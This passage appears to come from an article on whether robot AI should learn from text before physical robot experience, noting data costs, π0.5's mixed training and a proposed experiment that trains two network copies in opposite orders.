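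Starting with language is practical because the web contains vast amounts of text and pictures, while every hour of robot data requires a robot and usually a person to operate it. The two orders therefore differ in the amount of each kind of experience as well as its timing. If today's robots are clumsy, they may have had too little practice, and practising earlier would not help unless they also practised more. Some developers have made the order less strict by training on both kinds of data together, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.5.

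Pezzulo and colleagues are unsure how much the order matters, since it may be an accident of how biological intelligence evolved. Evolution could not have begun with language, because there was nobody to talk to. That explains the order in animals but doesn't show that it is the only one that works.

Engineers could test this more easily than biologists could. They could train two copies of a network on the same text and robot experience, one starting with the text and the other with the robot experience, and compare how well each planned for new goals. Networks tend to lose earlier skills when they learn new ones, and each copy might do best at whatever it was trained on last, so both would need a final period of training on a mix of text and robot experience.
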